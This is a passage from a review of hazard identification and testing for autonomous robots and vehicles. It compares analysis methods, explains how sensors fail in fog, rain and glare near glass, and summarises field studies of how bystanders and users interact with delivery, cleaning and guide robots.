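Hawkins and colleagues then have analysts consider how the surroundings, such as wet floors, could make an outcome worse. An analyst who did this for every entry, including those that look harmless, could catch the collision. But the table for a single decision would soon grow large. It would have 64 combinations if it distinguished a child, an adult, a bin and nothing at all, and 256 if it were repeated for wet and dry paving, with and without glare.

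As a check, Hawkins and colleagues recommend an independent review by somebody with suitable experience, or further analysis such as simulation. The robot, car and insulin pump in the guidance are illustrations, not trials. Hawkins and colleagues say that planned case studies will provide fuller examples.

### Looking at control

Analysts consider timing explicitly in system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The method treats safety as a problem of control, so it also covers accidents in which nothing is broken.

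The analysts begin with the losses they want to prevent, such as an injury, and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, which commands pass between the parts and what information comes back. For each command, they consider four ways in which it could be unsafe. Take the campus robot's command to brake:

- The robot doesn't brake, and hits the child.
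- It brakes when braking is dangerous, for example with a cyclist close behind.
- It brakes too late because glare has delayed detection.
- It stops braking too soon because the glare flickers and it loses track of the child.

Finally, they look for causes, including wrong information and missing feedback. The diagram can include people and organisations, which helps with the glass door. The university's buildings office decides when to replace a door. If the diagram shows no information going from that office to the robot's developers, the analysts can spot the gap before the door is replaced, but only if they thought to include the office. Dogramadzi and colleagues thought the theory behind STPA was promising for finding non-mission interactions, and planned to investigate it.

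### Comparing the methods

Hassall, Seligmann and colleagues, in *Human-system integration risk assessment for automation in mining*, tried four methods on the same systems. They held three one-day workshops, one each on autonomous haulage at surface mines, automated underground longwall mining and remotely operated coal-processing plants. Eight or nine people from the industry attended each workshop.

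In each workshop, the participants started with HAZID, in which they list unwanted events along with their causes, consequences and possible controls. They then used FMECA (failure mode and effects criticality analysis) to consider how each part could fail and rank the results. After lunch, they used SAfER (strategies analysis for enhancing resilience) to consider how people might behave. People may follow the procedure, copy somebody else, guess, or do nothing, and the analysts decide whether the design should encourage, prevent or tolerate each response. The participants finished the day with STPA.

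Hassall and colleagues concluded that no method was enough by itself. Participants found HAZID easy to use and the most useful for identifying threats. They rated SAfER best for judging the size of the impact and suggesting what to do next, and it had the highest overall effectiveness. FMECA helped with equipment failures, STPA with gaps in the design of control systems, and SAfER with human decisions. Hassall and colleagues suggest combining parts of several methods, starting with a diagram like those used in STPA.

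The different strengths are believable because they follow from what analysts look at in each method. The ranking is much less convincing. Each method got about 75 minutes, including the introduction, and that is very little time for STPA. The order never changed, so STPA always came at the end of a long day, when participants had already discussed the same system three times. HAZID may have benefited from familiarity, since mining companies often use methods like it. The ratings are also opinions about usefulness, so they can't reveal a hazard that all four methods missed. The systems were hypothetical, so there was no accident record to check the results against.

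The result also depends on the analyst's experience, the time available, the scope of the analysis and the involvement of people who know the work, according to the University of York's *Identifying hazards*, which gives guidance for healthcare robots. It warns that analysts who study a single task may miss conflicts between tasks, and that those who study only failures may miss the habits that keep people safe. For example, a hospital may officially forbid spoken medication orders, but staff sometimes break that rule to keep a patient safe. A robot built to enforce the rule could delay the patient's medicine.

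### What a complete classification leaves out

The case for ESHA is partly logical. Dogramadzi and colleagues argue that everything in the environment is either a background feature or an object, and that every object looks to the robot like a point, a line, a surface or a volume. If these categories cover everything, analysts who check them all should have a better chance of finding every reasonably foreseeable hazard.

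A classification can cover every possibility without helping analysts find hazards. For example, "doors" and "everything that isn't a door" cover the whole universe, but they wouldn't help anyone think of a child. ESHA has a similar catch-all, the "anything else" category for environmental features, and the ESHA paper acknowledges that it gives analysts no positive guidance. The method is useful when a category brings an example to mind, which logical completeness can't guarantee. The categories also overlap more than intended. In the care-home list, water on the floor appears both as an ambient condition and as a surface obstacle. Considering a puddle twice does no harm, but it suggests that the categories don't cleanly divide the features of a real building.

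People still have to supply the examples for each category. A glass door belongs under "terrain features", but the category doesn't help if nobody thinks of the door. The analysts of the rescue robot had the categories but lacked the experience to fill them. A language model might help by suggesting hundreds of examples, and Hodge and colleagues already use AI agents to generate edge-case scenarios. But even a model trained on a great deal of information about doors will lack recent details about a particular door unless somebody supplies them. The fair test would be whether the model finds real hazards that a competent team misses on the same robot.

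Combinations are even harder to find. An ESHA worksheet has a row for each object, so the campus team would have rows for wet paving, low sun, the glass door and the child. The team could write a sensible remedy in every row without noticing that the four together lead to a collision. The glare depends on the positions of the sun, the door and the camera, so it is not really an object or a feature.

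*Safety of Autonomous Cognitive-oriented Robots* (Ertle, 2013) describes "object interaction hazards", in which something a robot is handling interacts dangerously with something nearby. For example, a robot might safely carry a paper bag and safely drive round a lit candle, but it mustn't put the bag down on the candle. Ertle says that neither the standards nor other research had addressed this class of hazards. He proposes giving robots general rules about such risks that would apply in situations nobody had listed, but accepts that a robot's knowledge of hazards could still be incomplete.

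A team could extend ESHA by combining its categories instead of individual objects. The 15 categories at the lowest level make 105 pairs, which would take about nine hours to discuss at five minutes each. But the campus collision involves four categories (surfaces, ambient conditions, terrain features and humans). There are 1,365 sets of four, which would take about 114 hours. That is a long time, but not unreasonable for a robot that will work among children. The team would still have to think of a reflection when it reached the right set.

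Dogramadzi and colleagues themselves expect ESHA to be enough only for fairly simple robots that do a few tasks in predictable places. They think that as the tasks and places multiply, finding every non-mission interaction by hand will take too much effort, and a dependable robot will have to identify new features of its surroundings while it works.

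## Tests in rain, fog, glare and difficult buildings

Analysts can identify hazards such as low sun and wet paving through discussion, but only measurement can show how much later a camera will detect a child in glare. The measurements are easier to interpret with some idea of why each sensor fails, since fog that blinds one sensor may hardly affect another.

### How the sensors fail

A camera relies on ambient light. When the low sun shines into the lens, the pixels it hits reach their maximum value, and that part of the picture turns white. At night, the camera receives so little light that a person in dark clothes hardly stands out from the noise in the image. Raindrops and condensation on the lens blur or hide what is behind them.

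Fog removes contrast. *FogDrive* (2026), a dataset of simulated driving in fog, uses a standard formula for the brightness of each pixel:

*I* = *Jt* + *A*(1 − *t*), where *t* = exp(−*βd*)

*J* is the brightness the object would have in clear air, *A* is the brightness of the fog, and *t* is the share of the object's light that gets through. *t* shrinks exponentially with the distance *d*, and faster in denser fog, which has a larger *β*. Fog that leaves 5% of the contrast at 50 metres leaves 22% at 25 metres and 55% at 10 metres.

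Lidar supplies its own light, so it works in the dark, but its pulses have to cross the fog twice. If the laser light fades at the same rate as visible light, only 5% of it remains after the round trip to an object 25 metres away, and about 0.25% after the round trip to one at 50 metres. Droplets near the sensor also scatter some light straight back, which produces readings where there is no solid object.

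Radar copes much better because its waves are longer. A 77 GHz car radar has a wavelength of about 4 millimetres, at least a hundred times the width of a fog droplet, so fog barely disturbs the signal. Raindrops can be several millimetres wide, so this explanation doesn't apply to heavy rain, but according to *4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera* (2026), studies have found negligible effects on radar in rain too. However, water or dirt on the cover in front of the antenna weakens the signal, and reflections from the surroundings can make the radar detect a car that isn't there.

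Ultrasonic sensors time the echo of a short sound pulse. They work in the dark and detect glass about as well as brick. But they usually reach only a few metres, thick soft clothing absorbs much of the sound, and a smooth surface at an angle sends the echo off to one side.

Buildings cause problems for robots even in perfect weather. A laser pulse may go through a window, bounce off it at an angle, or come back too weak to register. A mirror reflects the pulse onto something else in the room, and the robot then registers that object as being behind the wall. Black surfaces absorb the pulse, and a wet floor can deflect it away from the sensor. Many robots work out how far they have moved by tracking distinctive points from one camera frame to the next, but blank walls and floors have hardly any. Lidar doesn't necessarily help, because the measured distances stay the same as the robot moves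 down a long corridor with parallel walls.

Engineers combine different types of sensors because each type fails in different conditions. That helps only if at least one sensor detects the object and the software gives its reading enough weight. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, sort the faults of cameras, lidar and radar by cause, and include a "synergistic" category for several causes acting together. They found that earlier work had considered such combinations "only marginally".

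### Two tolerable conditions

Bad visibility and a slippery road can together cause a collision even if a car can cope with either one alone. Suppose a self-driving car travels at a speed *v* of 15 m/s (54 km/h) and has a reaction time *t* of 0.5 seconds. Its stopping distance is *vt* + *v*²/(2*μg*), where *μ* is the coefficient of friction between tyres and road and *g* is 9.81 m/s². The car covers 7.5 metres before braking starts. Braking takes another 16 metres on a dry road with a coefficient of 0.7, or 57 metres on packed snow with a coefficient of 0.2.

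| | Sensors reach 80 m | Sensors reach 40 m |
|---|---|---|
| Friction 0.7, stops in 24 m | 56 m to spare | 16 m to spare |
| Friction 0.2, stops in 65 m | 15 m to spare | Hits a stationary obstacle at about 10 m/s |

The car starts with a margin of 56 metres. Halving the sensor range takes 40 of those metres and the snow takes 41, so the margin covers either one but not both. The fog and the snow reduce the same margin, even though the snow doesn't thicken the fog. The wet paving and the glare also reduced a single margin for the campus robot.

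A tester can predict this collision by addition, without testing fog and snow together, but only if they recorded the remaining margin in each condition and not just "pass". The two conditions can also share a cause, since freezing fog shortens sensor range and can leave ice on the road.

At 11.5 m/s, the car would stop within 40 metres even on the snow. To choose that speed, it needs good estimates of its sensing range and the friction before anything appears in front of it.

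### Clothing and streetlights

The effects of other conditions don't simply add together when combined. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2024) drove three 2023 cars at 25 mph (40 km/h) towards an adult-sized mannequin crossing a dark test track, varying its clothing and the lighting at the crossing. The cars' automatic emergency braking is meant to back up a human driver, and driverless cars usually carry more sensors, so the results are not failure rates for driverless cars. But carmakers have sold this kind of braking for years, and independent laboratories test it often.

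*High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), a summary by IIHS, the American insurers' road-safety institute, gives the following speed reductions with the headlights on low beam. A reduction of 100% means the car stopped.

| Car and added lighting | Black clothing | Reflective jacket | Black with reflective strips | White clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V, none | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
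| Honda CR-V, 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Honda CR-V, 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda CX-5, none | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| Mazda CX-5, 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| Mazda CX-5, 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |

Changing the mannequin's clothes from black to white made no difference to the Honda in the dark, and adding 10 lux of light while the mannequin wore black made little difference. With white clothes and the added light together, the Honda lost nearly all its speed. For the Mazda, the reflective jacket improved the result by 23 percentage points in the dark but worsened it by 22 points at 20 lux. Testing the clothes and the lighting separately and adding up the effects would not have predicted either car's results.

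Some of these differences may be due to chance. The Honda, oddly, did worse with white clothing when it had more light, and a few more runs might change that. The result for reflective strips is less likely to be chance, because neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed for them at any of the three light levels. Many road workers wear strips in a similar pattern because it helps human drivers recognise a moving person. Kidd thinks the moving strips probably confused the sensors, but IIHS says the reason isn't clear.

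The third car, a Subaru Forester, stopped in every run except one. In that run, the mannequin wore the strips under 10 lux of lighting, and the car still slowed by 82%. So other carmakers can probably solve the problem. But a combination that is dangerous for one robot may be harmless for another, so testers have to repeat the work for each design.

The American Automobile Association (AAA) ran a similar test with real high-visibility work clothing and four newer cars. According to AAA's *Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Evaluation* (2025), the cars avoided the target in 95% of daytime runs with that clothing. At night, the clothing's effect ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection. Overall, the cars avoided 60% of collisions at night, up from none in AAA's 2019 test. However, the track was straight, flat and dry, and the target always crossed at a right angle.

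### Making it rain

Test engineers can't wait for the right weather, so some simulate it in climate chambers and others spray water over a track. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) describes tests at 16 and 98 millimetres of rain an hour, but warns that the rainfall rate alone doesn't explain how the rain affects lidar.

Two laboratories can set their nozzles to the same rain intensity and get quite different results from the same lidar, partly because their drops may differ in size. The same volume of water makes 27 times as many 1-millimetre drops as 3-millimetre drops. Each small drop blocks a ninth as much light, so together they block three times as much. Small drops also fall more slowly, so more of them are in the air at once.

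*REHEARSE-3D* (2025) describes a more careful approach. Researchers used mobile sprinklers on an outdoor track and recorded drop sizes, wind and visibility as well as rain intensity. They also compared the artificial rain with real rain. Anyone who uses the data can at least check what kind of rain the sensors were exposed to.

The choice of test conditions matters as much as the quality of the rain. For the dataset in *Perception Characteristics Distance* (2025), researchers photographed a red car and a dummy pedestrian from 4 to 250 metres away on the Virginia Smart Roads test track in clear daylight, in rain by day, in rain at night, and in rain at night under streetlights. The rain always fell at 64 millimetres an hour. They took no pictures on a dry night, so the dataset can't show whether rain and darkness together are worse than their separate effects would suggest, which is what a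 developer worried about combinations would most want to know.

Natural rain can greatly reduce how often a camera-based system detects pedestrians. In *A Cost-Effective and Climate-Resilient Air Pressure System for Rain Effect Reduction* (2026), a detection system found a pedestrian 100% of the time in dry conditions and 8.3% of the time in December rain under dense cloud. A device that uses air pressure to reduce the effect of rain on the camera raised the figure to 41.6%. This suggests that water on the lens caused a good part of the drop, rather than rain in the air or dim light. The experiment was small, though, and a different camera housing might have kept the lens drier without the device.

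AAA's *Rained Out* (2021) tested whole cars in simulated moderate to heavy rain. Cars with automatic braking hit a stopped vehicle in 17% of runs at 25 mph. At 35 mph they did so in 33% of runs, as CarPro reported, and cars with lane-keeping assistance left their lane 69% of the time. The rise with speed makes sense because braking from 35 mph takes about twice the distance needed from 25 mph. The cars gave the driver no warning that the rain was affecting them. These percentages are too old to describe new cars.

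### What a rating test can include

Euro NCAP, which gives new cars in Europe their star ratings, changed its tests in January 2026 because carmakers could tune a car to a few fixed situations. *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment*, by Palao, Schram and colleagues, describes preliminary research on how some cars respond to small changes in a test. Traffic cones beside the car's path, a parked car or a partly hidden pedestrian sometimes led to much weaker braking, even in cars that had scored well without them. These are ordinary changes, and a city robotaxi passes traffic cones every day. The results are qualitative and the main comparison covers four unnamed cars, so they can't show how common the problem is.

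The new tests cover wider ranges of speed and impact position and add what Euro NCAP calls robustness layers. Five layers concern driving and the other road user's movement, such as a small change in a pedestrian's speed. Eight concern conditions that affect perception, including fog, sun glare, darkness and roadside clutter. In the main categories, the layers account for about 10% of the score.

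For the five movement layers, the carmaker predicts how its car will perform. Euro NCAP then picks one layer at random for each type of collision and checks the prediction on a track. For most of the perception layers, Euro NCAP relies on the carmaker's own road data, and it runs no track tests in rain, fog or low sun. The carmaker has to show that the function remains available in those conditions, with some loss of performance allowed, but this does not establish that the car will stop in time.

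The 13 layers make 78 possible pairs, though not all of them make sense for every type of collision. A laboratory that adds only one layer to each test covers none of these pairs. Palao and colleagues give understandable reasons for starting small. Laboratories must get the same result when they repeat a test, and carmakers would object to losing a star because the light changed. Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) therefore specifies in advance which variations laboratories use, including those for clutter and glare. Random selection makes it harder to prepare for a particular test, but the tests still cover only variations that somebody thought of and knew how to stage.

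Testers can already combine some kinds of weather. The engineering company AVL has a 1,700 m² hall that can produce rain and fog under various lighting conditions, according to Autonomous Vehicle Technology Expo's *How to develop validated sensor models in adverse weather conditions?* (2025). The German motoring club ADAC has used an AVL hall to test emergency braking in heavy rain and dense fog. A developer with access to such a hall could test the pairs of conditions that a rating body leaves out. The hall would be less useful for discovering that a car has trouble with reflective strips, because testers would see the problem only if they happened to put strips on the dummy.

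### Robots near glass

In any weather, an indoor robot that relies on lidar may plan a path straight through a glass wall because its map shows open space there. In *GlassGuard*, Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) drove a wheeled robot 2.1 kilometres through nine scenes, by day and by night, past glass doors, office partitions, frosted panels and tinted windows. They ran several mapping programs on the robot's recordings and compared the maps with glass that people had marked by hand.

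Their own program, GlassGuard, first finds glass in the camera image. The image doesn't show how far away the glass is, so the program looks in the lidar data for the frame around it and proposes a flat surface there. It checks the angle of that surface against the edges of the glass in the image. As the robot moves, the program deletes surfaces that later views contradict, such as those that cross floor that turns out to be walkable.

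The researchers used a map made of one-metre cubes to measure two kinds of error: undetected glass, which could lead to a collision, and false obstacles in open space, which could block the robot's way.

| Program | Glass ever mapped | Glass mapped from at least 10 m away | False cubes per frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| GlassGuard, panoramic camera | 85% | 48% | 15 |
| GlassGuard, ordinary camera | 82% | 33% | 17 |
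| MonoGlass3D | 61% | 12% | 290 |
| GlassRecon | 44% | 17% | 85 |

By these measures GlassGuard is clearly better, but within two metres of the robot, MonoGlass3D had 98% of the glass on its map, against 89% for the better version of GlassGuard. MonoGlass3D did this partly by never deleting anything, and it filled the map with hundreds of false obstacles. Marking the whole building as solid would prevent every collision with glass, but the robot would be unable to move.

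The remaining 11% matters because GlassGuard takes about 0.74 seconds to process a frame, and a robot moving at 2 metres per second travels 1.5 metres in that time. If a pane first appears on the map when the robot is a metre away, the robot may not have time to avoid it. Guo and colleagues show examples of planned routes that avoid the glass, but they didn't count collisions or successful trips. Their program assumes that glass is flat and nearly vertical, so it could fail in a lobby with curved glass.

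Another option is to add a sensor that detects glass more reliably. Hopkins, Murali and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Glass Detection and Reprojection using Sensor Fusion Onboard Aerial Robots*, fitted a drone weighing less than 300 grams with an ultrasonic sensor and a camera that measures distance with light. Their software finds the bright reflection from a pane and uses the distance to that reflection to fill in the empty area around it. The drone mapped rooms containing glass using a small part of one processor core. A pane seen at an angle would be harder to detect, since it may return neither the light nor the sound.

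### Letting software look for failures

In a simulator, developers can try thousands of scenes without wetting a test track or breaking a robot. They can also have a program search for scenes where the robot fails. The program runs a set of scenes, scores how close the robot came to an accident in each, then makes small changes to the most dangerous ones and runs them again.

The choice of score affects which scenes the program explores. Suppose it scores each scene by how far from the child the campus robot stops. The program first tries dry paving, wet paving and glare separately. It keeps the glare, because that scene came closest to a collision, then adds the wet paving and finds the accident on its fourth run. If the score were only "pass" or "fail", the first three scenes would all pass, and the program would have no basis for choosing which to explore further.

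*Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems* (2025) describes such a tool, Surrealist. Its developers first used it to generate difficult scenes for drones and later adapted it to find situations where four-legged robots have trouble avoiding obstacles. Other researchers vary the robot's starting position or, for self-driving cars, the traffic and the sensor readings.

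These searches are the most direct way to look for dangerous combinations, but they depend on a score that worsens gradually on the way to an accident. The reflection from the glass door occurs only when the sun, the door and the robot line up. If the simulated sun is ten degrees too high, lowering it by one degree leaves the score unchanged, so the search can do little better than try combinations at random.

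A search also can't find a failure that the simulator leaves out. In CARLA, a simulator for self-driving cars, bad weather mainly affects the camera images, according to *4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera*. The simulated laser beams don't scatter, so a search in CARLA's fog would not discover that fog shortens the range of lidar. That paper and *FogDrive* both add fog effects to the lidar data but leave the radar unchanged. This is reasonable for fog, but the radar in their data never has mud on its cover, so a car that relies on radar when the other sensors fail may look safer than it is.

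As a partial remedy, Possenti and colleagues offer free software that adds 94 kinds of fault, each at four levels of severity, to recorded camera, lidar and radar data. These include faults caused by dirt and bad calibration. Testing every pair of faults at one level of severity would take 4,371 runs, which is feasible on a computer. However, a recording can't respond to what the robot does. If a fault makes the robot brake late, the recorded pedestrian carries on as before, so the test can show that detection was late but not whether anyone would have been hurt.

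A failure in simulation is therefore a prediction that somebody has to check on a real robot. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (2026), a review of software testing in robotics, finds that simulators have trouble reproducing real physics, sensor errors and changing surroundings. It reports that developers commonly use simulation while designing a robot and physical tests to validate it. A braking failure that depends on one patch of ice is fairly easy to check, but to check the campus collision, the team would need wet paving, the right door, an expendable child-sized dummy, and the sun at the right height for perhaps twenty minutes.

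## Studies of users and bystanders

People near a robot watch it, guess what it will do next and change course, and the robot then reacts to that change. A braking test with a dummy can't reproduce this, because the dummy crosses the track at a set speed whatever the car does. Researchers study these interactions by filming and interviewing people around working robots, or by staging situations for volunteers.

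### Operators, lay users and bystanders

How well a developer can prepare people for a robot depends on who those people are. A worker who hands parts to a robot arm is a trained operator, and the employer decides who does the job and what they learn beforehand. Lesage, in *Considering human/machine interactions*, used STPA to analyse such an arm and included the operator in the control diagram. One unsafe action Lesage identified is failing to train an operator, who may then miss the robot's cues or stand in a dangerous place. The need to train a new starter can go unnoticed, but an employer can prevent this by keeping records.

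In *Safety Concerns Emerging from Robots Navigating in Crowded Pedestrian Areas*, Salvini, Paez-Granados and Billard (2021) use "lay users" for people who operate a robot with little or no training, such as a traveller in a powered wheelchair that steers itself round obstacles. The maker can still reach these users through a manual or an app. Bystanders share the space but neither control nor use the robot, and they may have no idea how it works.

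Bystanders are the hardest group to plan for because nobody selects, trains or instructs them. They can be any age, and some can't see, hear or move well. Salvini and colleagues imagine a robot that runs ahead of a jogger and breaks the strap of a passer-by's handbag. The maker refuses to pay because the jogger's manual, which the passer-by never had, included an instruction to slow down near other people.

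### When a robot stops

Without instructions, bystanders have to work out what a robot is doing from how it moves. For *Walking with Robots*, Brown, Pelikan and Broth (2026) filmed two cleaning robots for six hours in three public areas of a large European airport. They picked out 40 noteworthy moments and transcribed 22 of them in detail.

In one clip, a couple and a mother with her child are walking towards a robot. It would probably have cleared their path if it had kept going, but it stops in the middle. They stop too, because they can't tell whether it is letting them pass or is stuck. After a few seconds they walk round it, one pair on each side. The robot then sets off towards the mother and child, and she has to pull the child along, almost at a run, to get past.

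Brown and colleagues call this the halting problem. When a pedestrian veers to avoid someone, the movement also shows the other person which way to go, and the two keep adjusting until they have passed. The robot did not respond to that signal and moved into the space the mother had chosen. According to *Robots Among Us*, people also can't use body language and eye contact to read delivery robots the way they read other pedestrians and cyclists.

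The clip shows a gap in the campus robot's decision table. For someone in the robot's path, the worst result of "stop and wait" in the table was that the robot might block the way. The table treats the decision to stop as the end of the scenario, but at the airport, the stop led people to step into a new path just before the robot started again.

Politeness can make things worse. In another clip, a robot heads for the gap between the first and second people in a café queue, and they move apart to let it through. The robot stops and wiggles from side to side. The second person makes more room, but the robot turns away and goes round the end of the queue, where the third person has to get out of its way.

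The surroundings can also change within minutes. One robot was cleaning around a closed gate without trouble when a plane arrived and its passengers came through. It got stuck in the crowd behind a luggage trolley, and a supervisor had to drive it away. An ODD that lists "gate areas, passengers present" would cover both the quiet gate and the crowded one. The cleaners prefer to run the robots at night, which avoids most of the problem without changing the software.

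The robots moved around the airport without colliding with anyone, but stopping isn't always the safest choice. Salvini and colleagues point out that someone walking behind a robot can run into it when it stops suddenly, and they suggest that in a dense crowd a soft push might do less harm. It is unclear how soft the push would have to be. They cite tests with child-sized dummies in which robots of 80 to 200 kg, moving at up to 1.66 m/s, were unlikely to cause even minor injuries. But they also cite research on robot arms suggesting that a robot heavier than 16 kg should almost stop near people. A robot designed to push people would also need to distinguish between them, because a wheel that does no harm to a foot in a ski boot can seriously injure a frail person's foot.

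The airport clips are good evidence of how these encounters unfold from second to second. They can't show how often people have difficulty, because Brown and colleagues chose them to illustrate the robots' distinctive behaviour.

### Delivery robots on pavements

In *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By*, Cheon and Shin (2026) followed delivery robots on foot for a week in each of two Seoul districts. They chose places where robots had been working for more than a year, so that the robots would no longer be a novelty.

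People consistently gave way to the robots, which rarely moved aside. If somebody was in the way, the robot sounded a car horn or played a recorded voice asking them to let it pass. In the busier district, people walked fast, looked straight ahead and often talked on the phone. Few noticed the knee-high robots, and there were many near-collisions and last-minute sidesteps.

Walking beside the robots also showed that they honked only at people and stayed silent when a dog, a delivery box, a banner or another robot blocked the way. Honking clears the path only if the person can hear it, understand the request and move. A deaf person may not hear it, and a wheelchair user beside a high kerb may not be able to move aside.

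FreightWaves' *Socializing the autonomous robot* reported that the University of Pittsburgh paused its tests of Starship delivery robots after a student in a wheelchair said that one had trapped her in a kerb ramp. The robots apparently waited in the ramp before crossing the street. This seems like careful design, and pedestrians who can step off the kerb elsewhere would hardly notice it.

The robot and the student were also fairly likely to meet at the ramp, since neither can manage the kerb. A team that assumed robots meet wheelchair users at random points along the pavement would therefore underestimate how often they meet in the narrowest place. *Co-design Accessible Public Robots* (2024) notes that delivery robots and people with mobility disabilities have similar difficulties on pavements, and that the robots may become obstacles. *Sharing the Sidewalk* (Weinberg, Dwyer and colleagues,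 2023) also studied a pilot in Pittsburgh, and Cheon and Shin list obstruction and poor accessibility among the problems it revealed.

To find out how common such conflicts are, researchers also need to record uneventful encounters. In *Evaluation of Sidewalk Autonomous Delivery Robot Interactions with Pedestrians and Bicyclists*, Gehrke, Russo and colleagues (2022) studied the campus of Northern Arizona University, where delivery robots had been in use since 2019. According to the university's *Got robot delivery?*, the researchers set up cameras at ten sites for a week and looked for conflicts between robots and people. This method can give a rate of conflict, but only for the places and the week filmed.

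### Children, curious adults and helpers

Some people interfere with robots on purpose. Children in a shopping mall sometimes insulted a social robot, repeatedly blocked its path, and kicked or punched it. Over 13 days, researchers interviewed 23 children who had seriously abused the robot. Most were curious about how it would react or enjoyed abusing it. The interviews don't show what share of children behave this way, because the researchers interviewed only children who had abused the robot.

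Researchers have also built a statistical model of when children abuse a robot and combined it with a simulation of pedestrians, so that the robot could predict abuse and leave before it happened. This reduced abuse in a real shopping mall. Both results have been public since about 2015, so manufacturers can foresee that children may block or hit their robots.

Adults interfere too, usually without meaning any harm. In Seoul, passers-by touched the robots freely and fiddled with their antennas. Some opened the food compartments of robots parked outside restaurants, apparently seeing nothing wrong with it. If a robot set off while somebody had a hand under the lid, that would be a non-mission interaction that a list of pavement obstacles doesn't cover.

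Other people try to help robots. *Peek into the 'White-Box'* (2025) describes 15.5 hours of fieldwork in which passers-by stepped in 29 times, about once every half hour, to help a robot resolve an uncertainty. Brown and colleagues mention people in Tallinn who helped delivery robots out of the snow.

This gives some support to developers who don't design for rare problems and rely on bystanders to handle them. But the researchers also interviewed 21 people who walked away from the uncertain robot, and help is least likely to arrive on an empty street at night. Helpers are also untrained, and someone who frees a robot from a snowdrift may be standing in front of it when its wheels grip.

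### Comparing intended with actual use

In a factory, developers can write down where each person should be and check whether they are there. *Considering human/machine interactions*, by Fogliazza, Calegari and colleagues, describes a way to do this with cameras at a prototype workstation where workers and a robot handle pallets of parts for machining.

The developers first divide the workspace into regions and list which regions the worker and the robot should occupy at each step of the job. The cameras then track points on the worker, and the system compares the regions the worker occupies with the intended ones at every moment. Many mismatches suggest that the developers misunderstood how people do the job. The system also measures the distance between the worker and the robot's joints. The robot stops if a person comes within 0.5 metres, unless the task requires them to work closer together.

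The method can catch mistakes that the developers didn't predict. If a worker reaches across the robot to pick up a dropped screw, for example, the cameras register an arm in the wrong region. But the method would miss a worker who stands in the right region and picks up the wrong tool. Fogliazza and colleagues call a mismatch only a first hint of an unexpected hazard. They don't report how many workers they filmed or how often the workers strayed, so the method is still a promising proposal.

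It would be harder to use on a campus, because a passer-by has no intended position. The developers could record where people usually walk and look for departures from those routes. But if students usually cut across the robot's path, the system would treat cutting across as normal.

### Trusting a robot too much or too little

Developers sometimes count on people to notice that a robot is wrong and overrule it. Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, tested whether people do this in a staged fire. They recruited 42 volunteers, mostly students, and had a robot marked "Emergency Guide Robot" lead them to a conference room, according to Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*. A hidden researcher controlled the robot. For some volunteers, the robot first went into the wrong room and circled twice. For several others,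 it stopped moving and an experimenter said it had broken down.

While the volunteers were in the room with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. The volunteers opened the door and found the robot pointing towards an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had come in through.

All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, although it had just guided half of them badly. In other versions, the robot made obvious mistakes during the emergency itself. People then began to question it, but some still followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

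The result is striking, but the experiment was small. If all 13 people who saw a robot fail then follow it, as many as 21% of similar people could still refuse, at 95% confidence. Following the robot in the main experiment also led to an exit, so it wasn't obviously a bad decision. The dark room is better evidence of dangerous trust. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* gives other explanations the researchers considered. The volunteers may have known they weren't in danger, wanted to be polite, or thought they had to follow the robot to finish the experiment.

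In *Do Mistakes Matter?* (2024), robots made deliberate errors while bathing or feeding people. Younger adults trusted the feeding robot less after it began making mistakes, and their trust stayed low as the errors continued. Time pressure may explain why people react differently in a fire, since they have to choose a direction at once, while someone being fed can stop and think about a missed spoonful. Georgia Tech says that people in earlier simulations without a realistic emergency didn't trust a robot that had made mistakes. If so, a calm laboratory test could greatly overestimate how readily people will overrule a robot in a real fire.

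The opposite problem arises when a robot gives a correct warning and people ignore it. In *An Experiment Demonstrating the Link between Social Credibility and Safety*, Menon describes a trial with 30 people at the University of Hertfordshire's Robot House, a furnished home used for experiments. While they worked on puzzles such as sudoku, a robot interrupted them four times. It told them that the oven was on, that the kitchen power sockets were on, that some sockets were still on, and that a Pepper robot (a humanoid made by SoftBank) was overheating in another room.

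The robot behaved politely toward half the participants. With the others, it was abrupt, passed too close, approached from behind and faced the floor while speaking. The researchers recorded how many people responded to each warning.

| Warning | Polite robot | Rude robot |
|---|---|---|
| Oven left on | 79% | 50% |
| Some sockets still on | 71% | 31% |
| Pepper overheating | 79% | 56% |

Some people who did respond to the rude robot only looked around and left the hazard as it was. Participants with the polite robot also rated the same hazards as more dangerous.

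Menon calls the study preliminary, and the numbers are small. The description gives 15 people in each group, but the percentages fit groups of 14 and 16, since 79% is 11 out of 14 and 31% is 5 out of 16. With those numbers, if manners made no difference, the chance of a gap at least as large as the one for the sockets would be about 7% by Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples. That gap was the largest, so luck is more likely to have contributed to it.

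If the effect is real, it connects two parts of a robot that engineers might test separately. For example, a care robot may pass too close to someone because a new armchair has narrowed the room, and that person may then ignore its warning about the oven, even though the steering and the warning both worked as specified.

### How people adapt

People also change their behaviour as they get used to a robot. Someone who steps in front of a moving vehicle saves a little time but risks an injury. If *B* is the value of the time saved, *C* is the harm from being hit and *q* is the person's estimate of the chance of being hit, stepping out seems worthwhile when *B* > *qC*. Human drivers vary, so that chance is hard to judge. But if a robot has stopped every time for weeks, *q* falls towards zero, and stepping out will seem worthwhile even to save a few seconds.

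That estimate may be much too low, since a few dozen safe crossings can't rule out a substantial risk, especially in different weather.

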